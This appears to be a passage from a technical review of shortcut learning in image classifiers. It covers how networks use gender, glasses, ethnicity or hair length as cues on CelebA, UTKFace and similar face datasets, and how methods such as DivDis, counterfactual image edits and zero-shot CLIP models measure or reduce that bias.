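The balanced model also lets researchers check whether a network uses the gender information it contains. Achara and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the features in the last layer before the output. They measured its success with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen man a higher "man" score than a randomly chosen woman. For ResNet-50, the AUC was 0.982 with the biased model's features and 0.972 with the balanced model's.

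The two models therefore contain almost the same information about gender, even though one is far less accurate on its worst group. Finding gender in a network's features does not show that the network uses it to judge hair colour. A network can also become more accurate on conflicting images without losing this information.

OSCAR instead measures which parts of the picture influence the decision. It uses a third model, trained on the balanced set to predict gender. For each model and each test image, a standard explanation method marks the influential regions. OSCAR divides the picture into a grid, ranks the squares by influence and takes each square's median rank across all test images. It then calculates how closely the biased model's ranking resembles the gender model's, after subtracting what the balanced model's ranking can explain.

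For the biased ResNet-50, this similarity was 0.96 on a scale from −1 to 1. It fell as the researchers added conflicting images and eventually became negative. The maps of the squares responsible also shifted from the lower part of the face towards the hair.

Achara and colleagues also used these maps to correct the biased model without retraining it. They reduced the weight of regions linked to gender and increased the weight of those linked to hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% for ResNet-50, and from 17.2% to 38.0% for Inception V3. The location of the regions mattered, because ResNet-50 averaged only 21.1% when the regions were moved to the wrong places.

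However, the correction has limited practical use. The researchers chose its strength on three quarters of the balanced test images and measured accuracy on the remaining quarter, using each quarter in turn for measurement. The correction also requires a balanced model, and anyone who can train one could use that model to classify hair colour instead.

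## When the training images cannot tell the two attributes apart

The biased training set of Achara and colleagues still had 25 images in each conflicting group. Without those images, the correlation would be complete. If every man in a training set wears glasses and no woman does, a network that detects glasses gives the same correct answers as a network that recognises men. The two networks would also score the same on a test set with the same correlation, and more photographs of the same kind would not distinguish them. The film-actor sets EB1 and EB2 have a complete correlation of this kind.

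Reweighting the groups can't break the tie. With gender as the target and glasses as the incidental attribute, the weighted loss is

w₁ × loss(men with glasses) + w₂ × loss(women without glasses) + w₃ × loss(men without glasses) + w₄ × loss(women with glasses).

The last two groups contain no training images, so w₃ and w₄ have no effect. Both networks have a loss near zero on the other two groups, so no choice of w₁ and w₂ favours either network. Group DRO has the same problem, and Just Train Twice can't find conflicting images among the errors because the training set has none. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set requires labelled images from all four groups, so someone would have to find images for the two empty groups elsewhere.

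### DivDis step by step

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several rules that fit the training images and choosing between them afterwards. Their method, DivDis, uses one network with several output layers, called heads, that share all the earlier layers. It also needs unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, and some of these must break the association. Training works as follows:

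1. Adjust the network so that every head predicts the labels of the training images.
2. On the unlabelled images, make the heads' answers independent of each other, so that one head's answer says nothing about another's.
3. Keep each head's share of "yes" answers on the unlabelled images close to an expected share, such as the share in the training labels.
4. Repeat these adjustments until the training settles.
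5. Label a few of the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

The objective for steps 1 to 3 is

The total loss is the sum of the label loss over all heads, plus λ₁ times the sum of the mutual information over all pairs of heads, plus λ₂ times the sum of the share penalty over all heads.

For two heads, let p(a, b) be the share of unlabelled images on which one head answers a and the other answers b. Let p(a) and p(b) be the shares of these answers for each head separately, and q(a) the expected share of answer a. Then

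mutual information = Σ over a and b of p(a, b) × log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

share penalty = Σ over a of p(a) × log[p(a) / q(a)]

This invented example uses 100 unlabelled faces, 25 from each combination of gender and glasses. One head has learned to classify everyone with glasses as a man. The table shows four rules that the other head could apply to these faces.

| Rule of the other head | Faces on which the heads agree | Mutual information | Share penalty |
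|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses mean a man | 100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Glasses mean a woman | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Everyone is a man | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Recognise gender from the face | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Only the head that recognises gender avoids both penalties. A head that always gives the opposite answer still relies on glasses, so DivDis trains the heads to be independent rather than to disagree as much as possible. The rules "glasses mean a woman" and "everyone is a man" contradict the training labels, but a large network could memorise the training images and still apply either rule to new ones.

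The glasses head and the gender head disagree on the 50 conflicting faces, and only one of them is right each time. If both followed their rules perfectly, one label would be enough to choose between them. In practice, the heads make other mistakes, so Lee and colleagues used 16 labels by default.

Choosing the images at random takes more labels, because the heads agree on many of them. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the accuracies of the best head and the next best, Lee and colleagues prove that

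2 × (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best head with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For two heads that differ by 30 percentage points, that is 98 labels for 95% certainty. The bound is cautious. In a test on pictures that combined digits and vehicles, 32 random labels were enough.

A person could also choose a head without new labels by checking which parts of the training images influence it. This worked for the digits and vehicles, which occupied separate halves of each picture. It would be harder for lipstick and an open mouth, which are in the same part of the face.

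### The CelebA test

Lee and colleagues built four training sets from CelebA, each with a different pair of attributes, by removing the two smaller groups for each pair. They used CelebA's original validation images as the unlabelled set. None of the pairs includes the "Male" label, though lipstick is a close proxy for it. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Target attribute | Incidental attribute | Standard training | Group DRO | DivDis |
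|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% (70.9%) | 59.3% (71.6%) | 85.6% (90.8%) |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% (73.1%) | 61.3% (71.6%) | 68.5% (79.5%) |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% (87.0%) | 83.7% (88.2%) | 67.1% (80.6%) |
| Heavy make-up | Big lips | 23.0% (63.9%) | 21.7% (65.0%) | 73.5% (84.8%) |

DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of the four pairs. Just Train Twice reached 51.2% for open mouths and 59.8% for attractiveness, both well below DivDis.

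Group DRO improved on standard training for attractiveness and wavy hair, although it had no conflicting images to reweight. It can still balance the two remaining groups, which may reduce a network's bias toward the more common label. This could raise worst-group accuracy without providing information about which attribute is the target.

For wavy hair, DivDis did worse than standard training. The standard network was already fairly accurate on every group, so it probably relied more on hair than on cheekbones. In that case, forcing the heads to make independent predictions could not help much and may have disrupted a useful rule. Wavy hair and high cheekbones may be correlated in the unlabelled images too, in which case accurate heads for the two attributes would not be independent.

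The comparison favours DivDis because the other methods had neither the unlabelled images nor the 16 labels. Lee and colleagues therefore gave labelled images from the target setting to two alternatives, standard training and retraining the last layer. DivDis with four labels outperformed both when they had 128. How the heads are trained matters as well as which one is chosen. On bird photographs with completely correlated attributes, choosing between two independently trained networks gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for DivDis.

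DivDis is less useful when the training set does contain conflicting images. On the ordinary benchmark with blond hair as the target and gender as the cue, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when the researchers chose its settings by worst-group accuracy, but 40.6% when they chose them by average accuracy.

### How the mix of unlabelled images matters

In the worked example, half of the unlabelled faces conflicted. If all of them conflicted, the glasses head and the gender head would disagree on every face. Their mutual information would be 0.69, so DivDis would penalise them as heavily as two identical heads. If none conflicted, two accurate heads would always agree, and they could become independent only by making mistakes.

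Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested this on CelebA in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, with hair colour as the target and gender as the completely correlated cue. They compared a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers one after another with D-BAT, a related method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image. The table gives average accuracy.

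| Unlabelled images | D-BAT | DivDis, one classifier at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All conflicting | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Half conflicting | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| None conflicting | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best with the mix that suits its penalty. Here, scores differed by less than two points between the all-conflicting and half-conflicting mixes, but on pictures that combine digits and vehicles, a poor mix lowered scores by up to 30 points. Someone who doesn't know what the misleading cue is can't check the mix in advance. *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, a 2021 paper in which hair colour is the misleading cue, also assumes that the association is absent from the unlabelled images. It trains one network that favours shapes and another that favours textures, and each learns from the other's predictions.

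Unlabelled images do not fully resolve the ambiguity either. A flexible network that fits the training set could still label 20 new faces in 2²⁰ ways, more than a million, and most of these follow no sensible rule. Benoit and colleagues prove that a large collection of classifiers can disagree with each other and still include none that beats guessing. In practice, success depends on which rules a network learns easily. In their tests on birds and household objects, using the second-best network instead of the best lowered the score by up to 20 points, and training more classifiers did not make up for the loss.

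### Ethnicity, gender and age in UTKFace

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) examines which rule a network learns when several fit the training data equally well. They used UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. They divided each attribute into two classes and built a training set in which all three always changed together. For example, one class might contain only younger women of one ethnicity and the other only older men of another. The training labels fit all three attributes equally well, so gender is neither the target nor the misleading cue.

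The test set contains all eight combinations in equal numbers, six of which never occur in training. The researchers score the same predictions three times, counting ethnicity, gender and age in turn as the right answer:

accuracy for an attribute = average, over the eight combinations, of the share of predictions that match that attribute.

A network that uses only ethnicity would score 100% for ethnicity and 50% each for gender and age. Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network, each from ten random starting points. All three kinds relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the design, the networks relied more on gender than on age. This agrees with the film-actor results, where networks followed gender somewhat more often than age on the flipped sets.

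The networks classified matched images almost perfectly, but no attribute dominated completely. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue that nobody had labelled. But combining the three known attributes could produce a similar result. A network that chose the class indicated by at least two of the three attributes would score 100% on matched images and 75% for each attribute.

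### The explanation from the loss surface

A network's loss depends on all its weights. Researchers picture this relationship as a landscape, called the loss surface, with good solutions in its valleys. Scimeca and colleagues propose that the rules networks prefer occupy more of this landscape, so training from a random starting point is more likely to end at one of them.

To compare the rules, they first needed a network that followed each attribute. They trained these on all eight combinations, labelled by that attribute alone, and then examined the surroundings of each solution in several ways:

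- They plotted the loss for small changes to the weights. The valley around the ethnicity solution was slightly flatter than the one around the age solution.
- They moved the weights a random distance away and retrained the network on the completely correlated set. The ethnicity solution tolerated the largest moves before the network stopped favouring its original attribute, followed by gender and then age.
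- They found a path of near-zero loss from the ethnicity solution to the gender solution. Networks along most of this path followed ethnicity.

The retraining and the path support the explanation better than the valley shapes do. A numerical measure of curvature was highest around gender, even though networks preferred gender to age. The effects were weaker for faces than for simple drawings of coloured shapes, and the retrained face networks did not clearly settle on one attribute.

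Scimeca and colleagues argue that a rule takes up more of the landscape if it is simple, meaning that a short program could describe it. They rely on an earlier theoretical result for the probability that random weights produce a rule f:

probability of f ≲ 2^(−a × K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each additional bit of description halves this upper limit.

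Nobody can compute a rule's complexity, K, exactly, so the researchers estimated it by the size of the smallest network that could learn the rule. For the drawings, a network needed about 1,200 weights to learn colour, 4,600 for size, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. This order largely matches which attributes the networks tended to use. The researchers did not measure the complexity of ethnicity, gender or age. They suggest that ethnicity is easy to learn because networks can use skin colour, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

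### Does the preference hold in later work?

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, repeated the UTKFace design with 1,634 training images and 100 networks. They counted a network as following the attribute on which it scored highest. After standard training, all 100 followed ethnicity.

They then trained the networks to disagree on real images in which the attributes were not completely correlated. With a penalty adapted from DivDis, 94% of the networks still followed ethnicity and 6% followed gender. With the most effective penalty, 62% followed ethnicity, 36% gender and 2% age, but that penalty lowered accuracy on matched images from 92.0% to 84.7%. Training networks to disagree on unlabelled images therefore doesn't guarantee that many of them will learn the less preferred attribute.

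The same study replaced the real images with artificial ones. A generator trained only on faces with completely correlated attributes could produce some new combinations, such as a young girl, if the researchers stopped its training at the right time. These images worked less well than the real ones. With the DivDis penalty, 98% of the networks still followed ethnicity, and with the most effective penalty, 77% did.

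Research from 2026 offers two explanations for such preferences. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, compares learning to compression. A rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the bits needed to specify the training labels once the rule is known. Suppose the glasses rule takes 100 bits to describe, and the gender rule takes 1,000 but makes no errors. If 95% of the images are aligned, the glasses rule needs another 0.29 bits per image to correct its errors, so the gender rule has the shorter total length after about 3,100 images. If all the images are aligned, the glasses rule has no errors to correct, and its total length stays shorter however many images there are. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly artificial data changed features as the theory predicts.

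*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) instead emphasises how much a feature varies across the raw images. In a set of coloured digits where 90% of the images followed the association, colour accounted for about 25% of the pixel variation, and networks learned it early. Skin colour also affects many pixels at once, so either account could explain the preference for ethnicity. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment on faces would have to vary a cue's simplicity and the area it covers independently.

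The preference can depend on the network's activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used pictures that combined two images, each of which predicted the label. Changing the activation function shifted the network's reliance from one image to the other, but with enough training the network relied mostly on the simpler one.

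Networks may also learn more about the harder cue than their answers show. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on digits paired with vehicles completely ignored the vehicles in their answers, even when the vehicles were swapped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found that the strongest components of what such networks had learned did respond to the vehicles. If the same holds for faces, a network that classifies by glasses could still contain useful information about gender.

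### What each method needs from outside

| Method | What it needs besides completely correlated training images |
|---|---|
| Group resampling, Group DRO or retraining the last layer | Labelled images from the two missing groups |
| DivDis | Unlabelled images, ideally half of them conflicting, and a few labels or a person's judgement to choose a head |
| D-BAT | Unlabelled images, ideally all of them conflicting, and a way to choose a classifier |
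| Disagreement on generated images | A generator that produces the missing combinations, and a way to choose a network |
| A different activation function | Knowledge of which attribute the network should favour |
| Standard training | No further images, but the target must be the attribute that the network learns more easily |

DivDis uses a few labels to choose between its heads, and the same labels can show whether standard training is good enough. If a standard network classifies most of a small sample of women with glasses as men, it is probably relying on the glasses.

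## Adding glasses to a face and watching the prediction

A small sample of women with glasses can reveal that a gender classifier makes mistakes on them, but these women may also be older than the others or appear in different kinds of photographs. Editing avoids the comparison between different people. A researcher adds glasses to a face, leaves the rest of the picture alone as far as the tool allows, and checks whether the classifier's output changes. With gender as the target attribute and glasses as the incidental one, the effect of glasses is

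effect = average over images of [p(woman) with glasses − p(woman) without glasses],

where p(woman) is the classifier's probability for "woman" and both terms refer to the same face. An effect of zero means that glasses make no difference on average, though increases on some faces could still cancel decreases on others.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* calls this average the causal concept effect. Comparing real photographs of people with and without glasses can produce a very different number. Suppose a test set has as many men as women, and 95% of the women and 5% of the men wear glasses. A perfect gender classifier that ignores glasses would predict "woman" for 95% of the people with glasses and 5% of the people without them. The difference is 0.90, although the causal concept effect is zero.

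### Removing glasses with a generator

The CaCE researchers trained gender classifiers on subsets of CelebA with different correlation strengths. In one subset, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wear glasses, which reverses CelebA's natural association. If no image appears twice, that subset must be small, because CelebA has only about 2,165 training images of women with glasses, enough for about 2,280 women in total.

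To remove the glasses, the researchers used a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compresses an image into a list of numbers and redraws the image from them:

1. Train the VAE on the classifier's training images, with the gender and glasses labels as extra inputs.
2. Compress a test photograph of someone with glasses.
3. Redraw the face from the same numbers and the same gender label, but with the glasses label switched to "no".
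4. Subtract the classifier's output for the redrawn face from its output for the photograph.

In the paper's example from the 95% subset, the classifier's probability for "woman" was 0.88 for the photograph and 0.40 for the redrawn face. The effect on this face is 0.88 − 0.40 = 0.48, and the classifier's answer changes from "woman" to "man". In an example from a subset where 60% of the women and 40% of the men wear glasses, the probability fell only from 0.94 to 0.92.

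The size of the effect also depends on how clear the face is. A fall from 0.88 to 0.40 is a drop of 2.4 in the logit, the score that the classifier converts into a probability. The same drop on a face that starts at 0.99 would lower the probability by only 0.09, to 0.90, and the answer would not change. The average effect is therefore larger on a test set with many ambiguous faces, even if the classifier gives glasses the same weight.

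### How the researchers checked their estimates

For glasses, the paper shows only example images, with no average effect and no independent check. The researchers did check their estimates for blond hair, again with gender as the target, by comparing them with edits by StarGAN, a separate network that changes hair colour realistically. The table gives the estimated effect of blond hair on the classifier's output.

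| Blond women and men in the training set | StarGAN edits | VAE, photograph and redrawn face | VAE, two generated faces | Real photographs of different people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.057 | 0.152 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.468 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.642 |
| 98% and 2% | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.537 | 0.706 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.523 | 0.513 | 0.585 | 0.752 |
| 99% and 50% | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.209 | 0.376 |

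The estimates from the redrawn faces and from StarGAN agree to within about 0.01, while comparing different people gives a much larger effect in every row. But StarGAN was also trained on photographs of celebrities. If both generators added make-up along with blond hair, for example, both estimates would be too high and would still agree.

Researchers can check these estimates exactly only when they can make the change themselves. In one test, they pasted an object into pictures of bathrooms and showers. When 99% of the bathrooms and 1% of the showers in the training set contained it, the object's true effect on the prediction was 0.69. Estimating the effect from pairs of generated images gave 0.65, but comparing each picture with a redrawn version gave 0.35. The figure of 0.48 for glasses comes from the redrawing method, so it could be too low.

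The comparison could also be wrong because VAEs tend to produce blurry images, as Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. Part of the difference between the classifier's predictions for a sharp photograph and a redrawn face may be a reaction to blur. Replacing the original photograph in the comparison with a version redrawn with its glasses still on would reduce this problem.

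### Pasting glasses onto film actors

*Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* tested networks trained on a public gender dataset that nobody had biased on purpose. The dataset has 58,658 face images, mostly of film actors. A glasses detector found glasses on 11.19% of the men and 1.44% of the women it checked, so glasses were 7.8 times as common among the men.

The researchers trained three networks to predict gender. Two, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B2, are convolutional networks, which build their features from local patterns. The third, a vision transformer (ViT), relates patches from across the whole image. The researchers then pasted nine designs of glasses onto every test face, one at a time, and counted how many predictions switched.

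They repeated the training with glasses pasted onto random faces, regardless of gender. The table shows the results of standard training and of training with the insertion probability that led to the fewest switches. The last two columns give the F1 score, which is close to accuracy when the classes are about equally large.

| Network | Chance of inserting glasses in training | Predictions switched in the test | Switches from female to male | F1, original faces | F1, glasses pasted on |
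|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | none | 908 (7.80%) | 90% | 96.9% | 92.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 25% | 236 (2.02%) | 44% | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | none | 801 (6.88%) | 79% | 96.4% | 91.8% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 75% | 237 (2.04%) | 61% | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| ViT | none | 262 (2.25%) | 89% | 97.7% | 96.5% |
| ViT | 100% | 145 (1.24%) | 75% | 97.3% | 96.9% |

After standard training, between 79% and 90% of the predictions that changed when glasses were added went from female to male, as expected if the classifiers used glasses as a shortcut for "man". If half of the roughly 11,650 test faces are women, adding glasses changed DenseNet's prediction for about 14% of the women but less than 2% of the men.

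That shortcut can't explain the switches from male to female. A likely cause is that the pasted glasses cover the eyes and eyebrows, which contain evidence of gender. About 170 of EfficientNet's 801 switches were from male to female. If covering the eyes caused as many errors in the other direction, it would account for about 340 switches, and the shortcut would account for the rest.

Random insertion works because it makes glasses almost equally common in both classes. If a share r of a class already wears glasses and the researchers add them with probability p, the new share is

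r + (1 − r) × p.

With an insertion probability of p = 25%, about 33% of the men and 26% of the women have glasses, and the ratio between these rates falls from 7.8 to 1.3. Every insertion probability the researchers tried reduced the number of switched predictions for all three networks. For DenseNet, the remaining switches at 25% went about equally in both directions, so hidden eyes may explain most of them. Inserting glasses into every training image lowered DenseNet's F1 score on the original faces to 93.4%, perhaps because it had seen few uncovered eyes during training.

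The test glasses were new designs, but the researchers pasted them on in much the same way as the training glasses, at eye level and without rotating or rescaling them. Real glasses tilt with the head, cast shadows and reflect light, so a network could learn to ignore pasted glasses and still treat real ones as a sign of a man. The dataset includes at least 334 images of women with glasses, according to the detector, but the researchers don't report how accurately the networks classified them.

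### Hair length and other features

Some features are much harder to edit than glasses. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated why commercial gender classifiers made more errors on dark-skinned women than on other people. They suspected that skin colour and hair length were misleading cues, and tested IBM's classifier on 1,204 portraits of members of parliament.

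Muthukumar and colleagues edited skin colour by changing its brightness. The classifier had misclassified 33 of 212 dark-skinned women. Lightening all 212 faces corrected five of these errors with a simple method and nine with a more realistic one. They conclude that skin colour alone has little effect, but nine corrections would be more than a quarter of the errors.

The researchers found no reliable way to change a hairstyle and keep everything else the same, so they sorted the real photographs by hair length instead. Accuracy on dark-skinned women was 75% for short hair and 92% for long hair, compared with 90% and 99.5% for light-skinned women. Short hair was also more common among the dark-skinned women, at 72% compared with 46%. Based on these figures, if the dark-skinned women had worn short hair only as often as the light-skinned women, accuracy on them would have risen by about four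 points, which would leave most of the gap between the two groups.

Muthukumar and colleagues then trained other classifiers on features from crops that leave out the hair. With one set of features, accuracy was 66% for dark-skinned women and 81% for light-skinned women. They infer that hair length does not drive the difference. The result shows that a gap can arise without visible hair, but it came from different classifiers, so IBM's classifier may still have used hair when it was visible.

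In a third experiment, the researchers searched for the smallest part of each image that a network trained on CelebA needed to give the same answer. For women, this was mainly the lips, eyes and cheeks. The researchers suspect that heavy make-up in celebrity photographs is one reason.

Two years later, *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) varied hair length directly. The researchers used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into an artificial face. People rated 5,000 generated faces, and the researchers used the ratings to learn which changes to the numbers made hair longer or shorter. At first, shortening the hair also made the faces look more masculine, so the researchers removed the part of the change that overlapped with gender and the other rated features.

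The test images were 1,000 sets of eight faces that combined two hair lengths, two skin colours and two genders. People judged every face again, and these judgements counted as the right answers even when the generator was meant to produce something else. After the researchers removed ambiguous and fake-looking faces, 5,713 of the 8,000 remained.

Two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on a more balanced dataset, made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. Skin colour had a negligible effect. These findings are compatible with the 2018 result, because a classifier can use hair when it is visible and still have unequal error rates when it is not.

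Hair length hardly affected the errors on men. However, the generator often gave men a beard when it lengthened their hair, and the beard may have cancelled the effect of the longer hair. It also tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. Balakrishnan and colleagues could adjust their statistics for beards because people had rated facial hair, but they couldn't adjust for earrings, which nobody had rated.

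### Diffusion edits

Newer tests use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step. In *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025), the target attribute is age and the incidental one is glasses. A diffusion method searched for changes that would raise a model's age estimate for young people, and it often added glasses. To test this effect, the researchers masked the area around the eyes in photographs from CelebA-HQ and used an online editor to fill it in from the prompt "a person wearing glasses". The estimated age rose by about seven years on average.

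The mask keeps the hair, mouth and background unchanged. But the editor also redraws the eyes and the skin around them, so new wrinkles could cause some of the increase.

For gender classifiers, *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) edited features such as make-up. Adding the edited make-up images to the training set raised its classifier's accuracy from 91% to 95%.

Oueslati and colleagues warn that an automatic search for the smallest change that alters a prediction may end in an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that mean nothing to a person but still alter the classifier's answer. Diffusion models make this less likely because they tend to produce realistic images. That could be a drawback in a test for shortcuts, because a generator that has learned which features usually occur together may not readily produce the rare combinations the test needs.

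### When edited and real photographs disagree

| | Edited images | Flipped set of real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Faces compared | The same face with and without the feature | Different people |
| Photographs needed | Any face the tool can edit | Enough real examples of the conflicting groups |
| What changes | The chosen feature and anything the tool alters by accident | The chosen feature and everything that accompanies it in real life |
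| What the score measures | How far the feature moves the prediction | How often the classifier is wrong once the association reverses |

Comparing predictions for the same face with and without added glasses removes the doubt about the flipped set of real photographs with glasses, but a classifier that passes this test can still fail on real people.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*. Their target attribute is blond hair, and gender is the incidental attribute. They used a diffusion model to change the apparent gender of people in 720 CelebA test photographs. Five reviewers checked the results, and only 230 pairs passed. The model tended to remove make-up when it made women look like men, and the reviewers accepted this to avoid losing too many pairs.

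Jung and colleagues compared standard training with a method that penalises differences between a network's features for a photograph and for its edited twin, much as CoRe does for two photographs of the same person. They also tested their own method, which uses the standard network as a teacher and trains a new network to match the average of the teacher's features for the photograph and its twin. The group gap in the table is the difference in how often the network classifies men and women with the same true hair colour as blond, reported for the hair colour where that difference is larger.

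| Training | Answers changed by gender edits | Answers changed by hair-length edits | Group gap on real photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 points | 95.53% |
| Penalty on edited pairs | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 points | 94.10% |
| Average of the teacher's features | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 points | 93.08% |

The penalty made the network's predictions much more stable when only the face changed, but it slightly widened the gap between real men and women. Jung and colleagues attribute the wider gap to features such as hair length, which the gender edits are meant to leave unchanged. Long hair is more common among women, so a network that no longer relies on the face can use hair length instead. Edits to hair length support this explanation, because they changed more predictions after training with the penalty than after standard training.

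The researchers' method reduced the classifier's reliance on hair length and cut the group gap to 13 points, but lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. Reweighting the training images, which requires no edited faces, cut the gap to 24 points and lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

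## Models trained on images and captions from the web

Most of the classifiers discussed so far learned their task from labelled photographs, so researchers could count the images in each group and rearrange them. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from millions or billions of web images and their captions, and can judge hair colour without training on CelebA.

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same for a caption. Training moves the vectors of matching images and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify a new photograph, a researcher writes at least one caption for each possible answer, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair" and "a photo of a person with dark hair". The model picks the caption with the highest similarity to the image:

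similarity = (image vector · caption vector) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector)

A model trained on images and captions can classify a photograph by finding the caption closest to it. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen no labelled examples of the task. The model can still use gender as a shortcut for hair colour. If most web photographs with "blonde" in the caption show women, training moves that caption closer to women's faces as well as to light hair. A blond man's photograph may then be too far from the caption for the model to classify him as blond.

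### What "flipped" means without a chosen training set

The hair-colour tests in this section again use hair colour as the target attribute and gender as the incidental one. But nobody set the correlation between the two in the web data, and the researchers who run these tests have not measured it. Treating blond men as conflicting images therefore assumes that the web data has the same association as CelebA.

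Models trained on web images and captions probably learn some associations with gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) used automatic labels to audit a collection of 400 million web images with captions. About 42% of the people it located were men and 35% were women, and only 17% of the images showed both. Because a caption usually describes the whole image, a model can often link its words to the gender of the person shown. These figures don't measure how often blond hair appears with either gender.

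Web-trained models also lack a matched test set for comparison. CelebA's photographs come from the internet too, so these models may have been trained on some of them.

### Zero-shot results on hair colour

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares zero-shot models on CelebA and Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The figures for ALIGN and AltCLIP, two similar models, come from earlier work.

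| Model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.89% (84.27%) | 41.37% (68.48%) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 73.35% (81.20%) | 31.93% (83.72%) |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 69.69% (81.58%) | 35.36% (80.64%) |
| ALIGN | 77.2% (81.8%) | 50.3% (72.0%) |
| AltCLIP | 79.7% (82.3%) | 35.8% (90.1%) |

A network with standard training on CelebA's hair-colour task scored 47.7% on its worst group and 94.9% on average. All five models did far better on their worst group, but their average accuracy was more than ten points lower. One likely reason is that they never saw where CelebA's labellers drew the line between blond and light brown.

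The group sizes suggest that the remaining errors often have little to do with blond men. *HSFM* (2026) reports 180 blond men in the test set. A score of 78.89% corresponds to 142 correct answers out of 180, but no whole number of correct answers gives 73.35% or 69.69%. If the researchers used the full test set, blond men cannot have been the worst group for those two CLIP models. In that case, a low worst-group score can come from captions that set the boundary between blond and non-blond hair in the wrong place.

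On Waterbirds, the same CLIP models misclassified more than half of the images in the group they did worst on, which shows that such models can rely on shortcuts.

The wording of the captions also affects worst-group accuracy. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, obtained 68.9% for CLIP ViT-B/32 on CelebA, ten points below the figure in the table. They also tried 80 caption templates on five models. A randomly chosen template gave an average worst-group accuracy of 74.9%, and combining all 80 gave 73.2%. Their method, which picks the template with the largest difference in similarity between the two answers for each photograph, reached 80.6%.

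Ye and colleagues argue that a shortcut brings the scores for the two answers closer together, so a large difference indicates a good template. But a strong shortcut could also produce a large difference in favour of the wrong answer. On Waterbirds, the method scored 41.3% with CLIP ResNet-50, compared with 45.8% for a random template.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues instead use 128 reference photographs from each of the four groups. They lower an image's similarity to a group's caption if the image lies far from that group's photographs. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 84.94% for ViT-L/14 and 80.79% for ResNet-50, but left ViT-B/32 at 78.53%. The method requires no training, but it needs 512 labelled images. Retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on a little over 700 labelled images gave 86.9%.

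### Do larger models or datasets help?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights, trained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. They measured general ability by accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of objects, and reliance on shortcuts by worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars.

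UrbanCars consists of artificial scenes in which a model must classify a car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead the model. Together with the type of car, these two cues define eight groups.

The table gives rank correlations across the models.

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
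|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Models that do well on ImageNet also tend to do well on CelebA's worst group, but the tendency is much weaker on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

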